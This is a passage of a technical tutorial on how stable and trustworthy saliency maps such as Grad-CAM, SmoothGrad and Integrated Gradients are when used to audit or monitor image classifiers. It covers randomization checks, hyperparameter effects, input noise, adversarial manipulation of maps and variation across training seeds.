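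If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, random layers above them cannot make the score depend on it. A correct map therefore stays dark there before and after. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to dominate whatever the weights above them. Suppose $n_L$ features are each at least $K$ times as active as any of $n_S$ weaker ones. Binder and colleagues proved a result for a single neuron with random weights, from which it follows that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution with a probability of at most

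$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%, and it rises to only 15% with 25 times as many weak features. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, many class scores stayed close to their old values, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too. They recommend using the check only to test whether randomization changes a map, without treating a larger change as a better result.

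A method that fails the original check can still work in a detector. In the backdoor audit by Denain and Steinhardt, guided backpropagation did better than Grad-CAM with two of the three versions of LPIPS, possibly because its maps differ little among normal models, so even a small shift stands out. Randomization checks measure only the shift, whereas an anomaly score also depends on how much the maps normally vary.

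In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes for the parameter check, which they call the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages maps over slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a test of whether the map's complexity rises after full randomization. An already noisy map has little room to become more complex, so noise alone should no longer produce a good score. Both tests still use a randomized network, and a method can pass them without being sensitive enough to reveal a backdoor.

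### A steady map that follows the image

Saini, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *FedXCrop*, ran the cascading check on a classifier of crop diseases with 99% accuracy. They measured the rank correlation between original and new maps on 40 pictures of apple leaves:

| Part of the network randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (last layer) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
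| Also the four blocks below it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With a random classifier, the network can no longer link image features to a disease, yet the SmoothGrad maps hardly changed. Saini and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the check because much of its map reflects the structure of the image. Not every network gives this result. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), rank correlations fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. The crop pictures show single leaves against uniform backgrounds, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to them as well.

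These correlations can be compared with those between separately trained networks in the same crop study. Saini and colleagues used federated learning, in which several sites train on their own images and share only the weights, to train further networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy as the original. Retraining changed the SmoothGrad maps more than ruining the classifier did. Their correlation with the original maps was 0.61 to 0.67 after retraining and 0.75 after the classifier was ruined. The Grad-CAM maps changed more when the classifier was ruined, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 after retraining.

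On these figures, Grad-CAM could distinguish a ruined classifier from one that had been retrained in the ordinary way, but SmoothGrad could not. The comparison is rough, partly because the retrained networks were tested on 380 pictures of all crops. The ruined network also kept the original's lower layers, whereas a suspect model in an audit would have its own.

An auditor who chose the steadiest map could therefore pick one that depends on the image rather than the model. A map can also look plausible without depending on the model. The brightest point of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in more than 60% of pictures, compared with about 30% for Grad-CAM and 16% by chance. But diseased spots contrast strongly with the leaf around them, so a method that responded only to colour and texture would also find many of them.

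### Settings that change the map without changing the model

Every method has settings, and changing one can alter the map in a way that looks like a change in the model. In *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen found that many methods are highly sensitive to their settings. In some cases, changing only the method's random seed produced a different map.

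The main setting in Grad-CAM is the layer. The last block of the crop classifier has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell spans 32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A printed tag of 10 by 10 pixels fills about 10% of such a cell, and would fill 39% of a cell in an earlier layer with a 14 by 14 grid. The earlier layer can locate the tag more precisely, but its features are simpler and further removed from the decision. The two layers would produce different maps even for the same model and image.

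The choice of baseline has a similar effect on Integrated Gradients. Suppose a score rises by 5 for each unit of brightness in either of two pixels, whose values are 0.2 and 0.9. A black baseline of 0 gives them attributions of 1.0 and 4.5, while a white baseline of 1 gives −4.0 and −0.5. Changing the baseline reverses which pixel has the larger attribution in absolute value, even though the score is equally sensitive to both.

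For SmoothGrad, Saini and colleagues used 20 noisy copies of each image, with noise of a tenth of the image's value range. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same model produce slightly different maps. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes 80 copies instead of 20. An auditor can avoid some of this variation by adding the same noise to the image for every model.

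Maps from methods that mask or shuffle parts of an image depend on the patch size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Patches of 8 by 8 give finer detail but require four times as many tests. Feature permutation swaps a patch between the images in a batch and measures the effect on the model's performance. The patch's score therefore depends on the other images in the batch, so a monitor could produce different maps for the same image in different batches.

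The target class can matter more than any of these. A classifier with two classes may have a single score $S$, where a high value means "damaged" and a low one "healthy". The score for "healthy" is then $-S$. In the earlier worked example, the weighted sum before the ReLU was

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{which gives}\quad L_{\text{damaged}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L_{\text{healthy}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

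The two maps come from the same image and the same weights, but they share no bright cells. If a tester randomizes the classifier and draws each map for the predicted class, the predicted class may change and make the method look more dependent on the model than it is. Drawing every map for the original class avoids this.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps, which vision transformers don't have. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between tokens through a series of attention layers. To use Grad-CAM on one, the tester has to choose a layer and arrange its tokens back into a grid.

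In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) did this with a normalization layer in the last block of two transformers. They ran two checks on photographs of pets. In the first, they randomized ten layers and calculated one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For Grad-CAM, this was 0.69 on the smaller transformer and 0.57 on the larger, so the maps clearly depended on the weights. In the second, they shuffled the pixels of each photograph, which destroys every object in it. The Euclidean distance between the Grad-CAM maps before and after shuffling was 0.000 on both transformers and ranged from 0.026 to 0.101 on the convolutional networks.

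A run-time monitor could not use these transformer maps if they do not depend on the image, as the zeros suggest, but the zeros may partly reflect scale. Euclidean distance shrinks with the values in the maps, whereas correlation does not, and the choice of layer could have made those values tiny. In the standard design, the classifier uses only the class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches through attention. After the last attention step, the patch tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero. If Grad-CAM uses a layer after that step, it averages the class token's gradient with 196 zeros, which makes the weights almost 200 times smaller. Using a layer before the last attention step avoids the problem. A tester should therefore inspect the raw values and repeat the shuffling check with a measure that does not depend on scale.

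The result of a randomization check also depends on how the network was trained. In Cedro and Chlebus's tests of ResNet-50, a convolutional architecture, Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.59 when the network had been trained from scratch and by 0.90 when training had started from ImageNet weights. Passing the check on a published benchmark network is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass on the network an auditor has to examine.

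### When methods disagree about one model

Two methods can both be right when they mark different regions, because they measure different things, as plain gradients and Integrated Gradients do for a saturated feature. Disagreement between methods is therefore normal even when the model is sound.

No method is the obvious standard for judging the others. Cedro and Chlebus compared maps with masks drawn around the diseased area or the animal. They selected a map's highest-valued pixels, as many as the mask contained, and scored the map by the share that fell inside the mask. For ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, feature permutation scored 0.35 and Grad-CAM 0.26, while a random map would score about 0.18. On pet photographs the order reversed, with 0.31 for feature permutation and 0.37 for Grad-CAM, while a random map would score about 0.30. The masks show where a person would look, so a low score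 can also mean that the model uses other parts of the image.

Tests that avoid human masks can also conflict. In one test, Saini and colleagues removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and tracked the fall in the predicted probability. In another, they restored those pixels to a blurred image and tracked the rise. SmoothGrad did best on the first test and Grad-CAM on the second.

Methods that agree can also share a flaw. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, a variant that adds noise and uses random baselines, both scored 0.23 on the X-rays. They both multiply gradients by the distance from a baseline, so a flaw in that approach would affect both. Similar maps from Grad-CAM and feature permutation would be stronger evidence, since they work in different ways.

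A detector can use disagreement between two methods' maps if it compares that disagreement with the usual amount. If the maps normally have a rank correlation of 0.3 on a given network, a value of 0.3 on a new image is not evidence of an anomaly. If the correlation is usually 0.7 and varies little, a fall to 0.3 is worth investigating.

### Choices to fix before testing stability

Before measuring stability, the tester should write down the method and all its settings, including the layer or baseline, the noise and its seed, the patch size, and the rule for choosing the target class.

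The tester also has to settle how to process the finished map. Saini and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, a common practice that makes maps easier to compare by eye. Rescaling also removes any difference in overall strength, so a map with a peak of 0.001 looks as intense as one with a peak of 10. If a fault mainly weakens the map, rescaling hides the fault. The tester must also decide whether to keep negative values, how to enlarge coarse maps and which distance measure to use.

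A Grad-CAM analysis needs a rule for blank maps. If the weighted sum is negative in every cell, the ReLU sets the whole map to zero, and a rank correlation with it is undefined. Software that drops such images without warning could discard the cases in which the model behaves oddly. It is safer to count blank maps separately and compare how often they occur with how often they occur for normal models or images.

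The tester should settle these choices on models and images outside the final evaluation, then run the randomization check on the network being audited, using the distance planned for the detector. A sensible requirement for an audit is that randomizing the network changes the maps clearly more than retraining it does.

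## Measuring how maps change under input noise

After choosing a method and its settings, the tester measures input sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. This matters most for a run-time monitor, whose input images vary, because an auditor can give every model exactly the same image. A map can change a great deal while the prediction stays the same, because the prediction depends only on which class score is highest, whereas a gradient map depends on the slopes of one score.

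### Why the map can change when the prediction does not

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Within one region of very similar images, the same ReLUs are active and every slope is constant. At the border of the region a ReLU switches on or off, and the slopes jump. Take a score that depends on a single pixel:

$$S(x)=x+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

At a brightness of 0.49, the score is 0.49 and the slope is 1. At 0.51, about five levels higher on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the score is 0.54 and the slope is 4. If every other class scores below 0.4, the prediction is the same at both values, but the pixel's saliency quadruples. A step of the same size from 0.30 to 0.32 would not change the saliency.

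With more than one pixel, a jump in the gradient can also change which pixel looks important. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) constructs a function of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates between them. At $a=20$ and $b=11.9$, the function equals 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so a saliency map marks only $a$. Raising $b$ to 12.1 increases the function to 16.1 and changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map then marks only $b$.

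A smooth network has no such jumps. To get one, replace the ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta u}\right)$$

which rounds off the corner. The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the corner and the closer the function comes to a ReLU. The slope now changes gradually, and the rate at which it changes is the curvature. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient cannot change by more than the largest curvature near the image multiplied by the distance moved. In the one-pixel example the largest curvature is $3\beta/4$. With $\beta=10$, the step from 0.49 to 0.51 can change the slope by at most 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.15, and it does change it by almost exactly that, from 2.425 to 2.575. With $\beta=1000$ the slope goes from 1 to 4 as before, while the bound is 15 and therefore useless.

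Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a similar bound for changes that leave the score exactly the same. They scale the gradient to length one, call the result $h$, and compare two images $p$ and $p_0$ that have equal scores:

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface formed by images with that score, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. If the surface curves a lot, this path can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look the same may have very different maps. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ increases, so it gives no guarantee for an ordinary ReLU network.

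### Average and maximum sensitivity

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the map of image $x$ and $\delta$ a small change to the image. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a radius $r$. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines an average as well, taken over whatever distribution of changes the tester chooses:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|,\qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}=\mathbb E_\delta\,\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|$$

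If the maps of five noisy copies lie 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.59 from the original map, the average is 0.20 and the maximum is 0.59. The average predicts how noise will affect a typical score, while the maximum shows the occasional large jumps that cause false alarms at a strict threshold.

Yeh and colleagues estimated the maximum from 50 random changes, in which no pixel value moved by more than 0.1. They first scaled each map to length one, because otherwise a method with larger values would seem more sensitive. Two scaled maps are 0 apart if identical, 1.41 apart if their marked areas do not overlap, and 2 apart if they differ only in having every sign reversed. Because an image has many thousands of pixel values, 50 random changes are very unlikely to come near the true maximum, so published max-sensitivity figures mostly describe how maps respond to random noise.

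Each draw of noise requires a new map, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, so the test is slow for computationally intensive methods. Yeh and colleagues note that a method that returns the same map for every image gets the best possible score, zero.

### Setting up the test

The noise added in the test should resemble the noise the monitor will encounter in use. For sensor noise, the operator can photograph one scene repeatedly and measure how much the pixel values vary. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) gives an example of the procedure, using classifiers that detect malware in images made from program files. For 50 images per type of transformation, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 on the 0–255 scale, recomputes the Grad-CAM map with the same frozen network,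 and compares the new map with the original by rank correlation, mean squared error, SSIM and the overlap of their top 20% of pixels. But program files have no sensor noise, so the test shows whether the maps are numerically stable, not how they would vary in use.

Next, the tester sets aside the images whose predicted class changes, since maps for different classes are expected to differ. This check is weak, because the class can stay the same while its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.51. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* requires similar maps only where the model's outputs are also similar. The tester should still record how many images are set aside, because the monitor will also receive such images in service and may be right to flag them.

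The tester then measures how much noise changes the score the monitor uses, which may not be a pixel-by-pixel distance. Suppose a monitor scores each map by its concentration, the share of the map's total that falls in the brightest 20% of pixels. Normal images average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and faulty predictions average 0.48, so the gap is 2.4 standard deviations. If noise rearranges the bright pixels but changes the concentration by only about 0.02, the total standard deviation rises to 0.054 and the gap shrinks only to 2.2 standard deviations. The map would still work well for this monitor, even though it would do badly on a sensitivity test.

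Finally, the tester compares the effect of noise with the effect of real anomalies, preferably on the same images. To test a monitor meant to catch reliance on printed tags, the tester uses a model known to rely on them and adds noise to some copies of a picture and a tag to others. The method is promising if the tag changes the score much more than the noise does.

### Random noise, corruptions and worst-case changes

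Random noise is the mildest of these disturbances, but it still replaced most of the top pixels in experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues. They tested three methods on a small network called SqueezeNet, using 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The methods were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. The noise disturbed local patches of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. A monitor that uses the centre or spread of a map should therefore be less affected by noise than one that compares individual pixels.

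Blur, fog and image compression are common corruptions. They change many pixels in a coordinated way and often damage the prediction too. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) measured this for networks that first score concepts with human names and then predict the class from those scores. Its explanations are lists of concept scores, not attribution maps, but the pattern matters for a monitor. The table gives the correlation between explanations of the clean and corrupted images, and the accuracy, at the lowest and highest of five severities in one set of results:

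| Corruption | Correlation, mild | Correlation, severe | Accuracy, mild | Accuracy, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.80 | 0.36 | 61% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.78 | 0.21 | 59% | 8% |
| JPEG compression | 0.81 | 0.54 | 62% | 31% |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.51 | 60% | 33% |

Explanations and accuracy deteriorated together, so many of the changed explanations probably belonged to wrong predictions. An alarm on a heavily blurred image would then often be correct. Mildly corrupted images that the model still classifies correctly are the problem for a monitor.

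The effect of corruption on the maps also varies by network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared maps for clean and corrupted blood cell images across several malaria classifiers and found the lowest rank correlations for EfficientNet, so results from one architecture may not hold for another.

A worst-case change is one chosen to disturb the map. Ghorbani and colleagues found that such changes disrupted maps far more than random noise of the same size, even though the predicted class stayed the same and the confidence hardly moved. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the map's focus shifted from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, but it could still be disrupted.

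Dombrowski and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to an image could make its map resemble almost any chosen target, such as the map of a different photograph. They tested six methods on 100 images each with VGG-16, a standard network, and got comparable results on three other architectures. Every image kept its predicted class, and the class outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

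Part of the reason for the difference between random and worst-case changes is the number of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a model with a single neuron, $S=g(w^\top x)$, where $w$ has length one. A small change $\delta$ alters every pixel's slope by the same proportion, approximately

$$w^\top\delta\;\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If each of $d$ pixel values moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the contributions to $w^\top\delta$ mostly cancel and leave a total of around $\varepsilon$. When the weights are equal in size, the largest possible total is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which is about 390 times larger for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In this model the ranking of the pixels stays the same, because all slopes change by the same factor. A deep network combines many neurons whose slopes change by different factors, so the ranking can change.

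Tests with random noise therefore provide little information about what an attacker could do. The worst case is too strict a standard for a factory camera whose images nobody tampers with. But a monitor meant to catch deliberate attacks must account for it, since an attacker might be able to keep the map looking normal.

### A shift that the model ignores

A map can also change when the network's computation doesn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It had the same weights, but its first-layer biases were adjusted to cancel the shift exactly, so both networks gave the same outputs and reached 98.3% accuracy.

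Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, but multiplying the gradient by the image produced different ones. For example, a pixel of 0.9 with a gradient of 2 has an attribution of 1.8 in the first network, but the second network encodes the same pixel as −0.1, so its attribution is −0.2. Integrated Gradients produced different maps when the baseline was zero, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. The maps matched when the baseline was black, because the pixel is 0.9 above black in both encodings.

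Integrated Gradients with a black baseline failed when the shift was a pattern instead of a constant. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered box to every input and again adjusted the first layer to cancel it, but the box still appeared in the maps. SmoothGrad did not help, because averaging maps over noisy copies of the input does not remove the underlying method's sensitivity to the shift.

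This kind of change is a risk whenever a developer alters the preprocessing. Stored reference maps may no longer match, and the monitor would then raise alarms about a model that works exactly as before. Audits that compare models with different pixel encodings face the same risk. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data, which removes the effect of a constant shift for some methods but does not protect against every transformation.

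### Recent comparisons of methods

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured average sensitivity on 100 ImageNet photographs for three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, ViT. They tested Grad-CAM++, a variant that adds higher-order derivatives to Grad-CAM's weighting, but not plain Grad-CAM. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and records the effect on the output. Ra-NEM, their own method, trains a second network to predict the map. Lower values mean steadier maps:

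| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.89 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| RISE | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM++ was much steadier than the two methods that work pixel by pixel. The same is plausibly true of the whole Grad-CAM family, because its maps are coarse and combine gradients from many positions, so local jumps partly cancel. On the transformer, Grad-CAM++ was the least steady of the five methods. Møller and colleagues remark that its maps there were scattered over the image, possibly because smoothing works poorly with a transformer's patches. The figure of 2.67 is too large for maps of length one, so these values can't be compared with those of Yeh and colleagues.

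Some of the steadier methods take a long time to run or train. RISE took about 9 seconds per map on ResNet50, so a test with 50 noisy copies takes nearly eight minutes per image, while plain gradients take less than half a second for the same test. Ra-NEM took 0.003 seconds per map, but it first needed 12 minutes of training for that one network. An auditor would have to train it separately for the candidate and for every reference model, and differences between training runs could add to the distance between the maps.

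*CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions, computed plain Grad-CAM maps for 3,000 training images before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which people can't see. The mean SSIM between the two maps was 0.76, but individual images ranged from 0.45 to 0.97, and 24.8% fell below 0.7. A monitor that treated an SSIM below 0.7 as a sign of a fault would flag about a quarter of such images because of invisible noise alone.

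*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports less favourable results for a classifier that detects AI-generated pictures, using 184 images. With noise of 0.03, max-sensitivity was between 0.91 and 1.09 for Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM on a transformer, and Grad-CAM++. The study's conclusion that the noise reordered the pixels' importance almost arbitrarily may be too strong. If the maps had length one, these distances would mean a cosine similarity of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and they are the worst of several noise draws. Constant maps, included as controls, scored 0.00. The three methods predicted the effects of changing the image no better than these controls did, so their higher sensitivity did not come with greater accuracy.

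### Remedies and what they cost

SmoothGrad can lower sensitivity considerably, but doesn't always. When Yeh and colleagues applied it with 200 noisy copies per image, the max-sensitivity of plain gradients on handwritten digits fell from 0.86 to 0.23. The max-sensitivity of gradients multiplied by the image fell from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but stayed at 1.15 on CIFAR-10.

Averaging can also make a map more accurate. In the two-input function above, the gradient at $b=11.9$ gives $b$ no importance, but raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the function from 16 to 18. The average gradient over a wide neighbourhood is close to (0.5, 0.5), which better describes the influence of both inputs. Yeh and colleagues measured such errors as infidelity, the mean squared difference between the change in score predicted from a map and the actual change. As they smoothed maps of handwritten digits over wider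 neighbourhoods, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell and then rose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of noise level as a trade-off between locality and stability, because SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed model instead of the original one. For a detector, losing locality can matter more than gaining stability. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) warns that averaging Grad-CAM++ maps over noisy copies of the input can suppress fine detail that distinguishes classes, and a printed tag or a backdoor trigger may be such a detail. SmoothGrad maps can also depend only weakly on the model, as the randomization check on the crop classifier showed.

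Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing the ReLUs with softplus functions when computing the map, while leaving the network unchanged for prediction. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each. For a network with one layer, they prove that the result equals SmoothGrad averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, given a suitable kind of noise. On deeper networks, the two methods produced similar-looking maps and gave comparable protection against worst-case changes to the input. A softplus parameter $\beta$ of about 1 worked well.

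In the one-pixel example, both the small step from 0.49 to 0.51 and the large step from 0 to 1 change the slope by 3 without smoothing. With $\beta=1$, the small step changes it by only 0.015 and the large step by 0.73, so a monitor could tell them apart. But smoothing also suppresses the evidence of a fault that depends on a small input change, as an adversarial image does.

Developers can also train the network so that its gradients vary less. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, does this as a side effect. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on handwritten digits. For gradients multiplied by the image, the adversarially trained network had lower sensitivity (0.21 versus 2.32) and lower infidelity (0.36 versus 2.42). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing.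 *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reduces curvature indirectly during training, but finds that in vision transformers with standard attention, robustness depends on how widely the attention spreads.

An auditor cannot use these training methods, because retraining changes the model being audited. The owner of a monitored model can retrain it, but must then collect new maps for normal inputs and set a new threshold. Retraining may also change which features the model relies on. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* cites evidence that robust networks depend more on shape, which could remove some shortcuts and leave others.

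None of these remedies guarantees a stable map for an ordinary ReLU network. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers guarantees for individual pixels, but only in a smoothed map, and applies them to 12 attribution methods, including Grad-CAM.

### When the map ought to change

Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the attribution methods for their results, since a gradient map can be correct both before and after the input changes. Yeh and colleagues also accept that some sensitivity is natural. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that most robustness tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, and so count the network's weaknesses against the attribution method. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs to separate the network's weaknesses from the method's.

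The reply is convincing for gradient maps, which are meant to show only slopes. It does not apply to the failures that Kindermans and colleagues found, because both networks computed the same thing and had the same slopes. It is also less convincing when people use the map to see what the prediction depends on. In the one-pixel example, raising the brightness from 0.49 to 0.51 does not make the pixel four times as important to the whole score.

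A correct map can still cause a monitor to raise a false alarm. If harmless noise moves an image across a boundary where the network's gradients change abruptly, the operator has to review a sound prediction. This burden is the same whether the saliency method or the network caused the map to change, but the repair differs. A baseline that suits the pixel encoding can remove changes introduced by the method, whereas changes that come from the network call for smoothing, retraining or a coarser summary of the map.

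The network's sensitivity may also be worth reporting separately from the map's. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction of small input change that most affects the map with the direction that most affects the prediction, and found them nearly perpendicular. A map can therefore change under noise even when the prediction is steady, so some detectors add noise on purpose and measure both.

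## Measuring how maps change with the random seed and the architecture

Unlike input noise, which changes only the image, retraining with a new random seed changes the network. The retrained network may base its predictions on different parts of an image even if its architecture, training data and accuracy stay the same. This variation matters in every audit, and in monitoring whenever the owner retrains the model.

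### Why equally accurate networks use different evidence

Training images often contain more clues than a network needs. Suppose every horse picture in the training data has a copyright tag and no other picture does. A simple model computes the score $S=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if a horse is present, $x_2$ is 1 if a tag is present, and each is otherwise 0. The model is trained to score 1 on horse pictures and 0 on all others. Any two weights that add up to 1 achieve this.

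The random starting weights determine which solution the model reaches. Because the two features always have the same value in training, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. A model that starts with weights of 0.4 for the horse and −0.2 for the tag ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and relies mainly on the horse. One that starts with −0.1 and 0.3 ends with 0.3 and 0.7, and relies mainly on the tag. Their predictions are identical as long as horses and tags occur together, but their gradients rank the two features in opposite orders.

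Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that a classifier's predictions place almost no limit on its gradient. Given a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of its score, and any bounded, continuous and piecewise smooth function $g$, they construct a second classifier that predicts the same labels but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except near the decision boundary. For example, if the first classifier predicts "positive" whenever $x>0$, the second can use $\sin x+2$ on the positive side and $\sin x-2$ on the negative side. Its scores have the same signs as the first classifier's, but its slope is $\cos x$, whatever the slope of the first. The theorem doesn't establish whether training produces such networks, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

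### What each source of randomness contributes

A random seed usually sets the network's initial weights, the order of the training data, and which units dropout randomly switches off at each training step. The order of the data determines which images are in each batch, the small group used to compute one update.

Apicella and colleagues separated the effects of initialization, data order and dropout on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of clothing. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these factors varied, and further pools in which all three varied. Average accuracy on each benchmark was almost the same in every pool. They then compared the maps of networks that predicted the same class, using plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, a masking method, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backward through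 the network.

They measured top-k overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of values. On tabular data, initialization generally produced the lowest overlap. On the two image sets, the sources of variation differed much less in their effect. Overlap on images was also nearly the same whether they compared only networks within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy or all those within 3 points. An auditor therefore can't expect to reduce seed variation much by keeping only the most accurate reference models.

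Two random top-10% sets share about 10% of their members, or about 31 of 307 values for a CIFAR-10 image, give or take 5. The expected share is the same for images and tabular data, and having more values only brings the actual overlap closer to 10%. This contradicts Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that accidental agreement is more likely on images because they have more values.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, also found little difference between sources of randomness, though they measured predictions and internal features instead of maps. They trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each source. Two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only initialization varied, 10.6% when only data order varied, 10.7% when only the random cropping and flipping of training images varied, and 10.7% when everything varied. Even tiny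 rounding differences between runs of a graphics-card library led to 10.5% disagreement.

The sources have such similar effects because training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the training data, the altered network's accuracy was 41% and the original's was 31%. Both ended at about 90%, but networks altered this way varied roughly as much as networks with entirely different initial weights.

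Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, tested initialization on the maps themselves. They trained many networks, calculated the average map $\mu$ of an image and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and compared the overall size of the two:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than what their maps have in common. For plain gradients on ResNet18, the ratio was 0.69 when initialization varied and 0.83 when it was fixed. Part of this rise comes from the average map, which now includes whatever is peculiar to the one starting point. If $V$ is the total variance and $B$ the part due to initialization, then roughly

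$$\frac{0.69^2\,V+B}{V-B}=0.83^2,\qquad\text{so}\quad B\approx0.12\,V$$

By this estimate, giving all the networks the same starting weights would remove only about an eighth of the variance, so an auditor cannot make reference maps agree this way.

### How far apart the maps are

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks for each of three architectures on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratios:

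| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradients | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

If the networks' deviations from the average map are independent, two maps have a cosine similarity of about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. For ResNet18, this is 0.26 with plain gradients and 0.85 with last-layer Grad-CAM. The comparison favors Grad-CAM because its maps normally contain no negative values, which makes any two of them somewhat similar. Even independent random values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would give an SNR of 1.73. Still, Woerl and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods with SSIM on four example images.

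In smaller networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, wider layers raised the ratio for plain gradients, while extra layers and ReLUs lowered it. The noise floor measured on one network therefore does not apply to a deeper or narrower one.

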